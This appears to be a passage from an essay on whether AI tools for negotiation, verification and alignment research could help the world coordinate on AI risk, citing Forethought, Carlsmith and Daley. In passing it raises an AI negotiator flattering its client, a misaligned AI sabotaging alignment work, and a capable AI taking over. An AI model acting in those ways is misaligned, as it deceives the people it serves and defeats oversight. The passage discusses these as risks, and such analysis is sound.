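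Another cause is the bad equilibrium, in which nobody can safely move first. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI negotiators that would learn what each side wants and work through a neutral AI mediator, which could hear both sides' secrets without passing them on. An AI inspector could also examine confidential records and report only whether a country had kept its promise. Forethought admits that systems secure enough for high-stakes negotiations do not exist yet, and that an AI negotiator might please its client instead of serving the client's interests. It suggests starting with small disputes, such as the temperature of an office. Of the six main technologies it describes, it ranks confidential verification as the least achievable with present technology, although a deal between America and China would probably need it most.

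Forethought argues that people could bring some of these tools forward by months or even years by collecting the right training data and making the tools easy to use. That could matter a great deal if it meant a verification method arrived just before the systems it had to restrain. People who expect little of governments should like that nobody needs a government's permission to build the tools, though governments would still have to use them.

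Critics quoted by Carlsmith say that using AI to do alignment research gets the order wrong, because people must solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI to help. He takes several versions of this objection seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is any good, a misaligned AI might sabotage that work, and an AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over. He also worries that companies will not invest enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to build an AI that could do alignment research, reportedly went short of computing power.

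The same tools could also do harm. Better negotiation could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup. Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity* discusses whether coordination tools are more likely to produce healthy cooperation or collusion. Better monitoring can also make a treaty harder to agree on. Daley explains that an AI able to detect forbidden training could also infer a laboratory's secrets from harmless-looking records. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating, and opponents of the treaty can then demand still more access.

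The most serious objection is that tools do little where leaders lack the will to use them. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and no seismologist had calculated either. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Some specialists reject limits on AI however good the inspections are. An example is the July 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026).

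Carlsmith concedes that if governments could already impose a worldwide pause and lack only the political will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help. But he argues that understanding the risks better, and being better able to find and enforce acceptable agreements, could still make a meaningful difference. That seems right for a leader who refuses a pause because he doubts the danger or expects his rival to cheat. It is much less plausible for a leader who refuses because he profits from the race, and that kind of incentive is the remaining cause of inadequacy on Yudkowsky's list.

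By the two-world model's rough estimate, if AI tools raised an incompetent world's chance of passing each of the five gates from 40 to 60 percent, the pessimist's p(doom) would fall from 93 to 87 percent. If two of the gates depended only on will and stayed at 40 percent, it would fall just to 91 percent. A good test of Carlsmith's reply would be whether a government ever reverses a decision to race because an AI forecast or inspection gave it better evidence.
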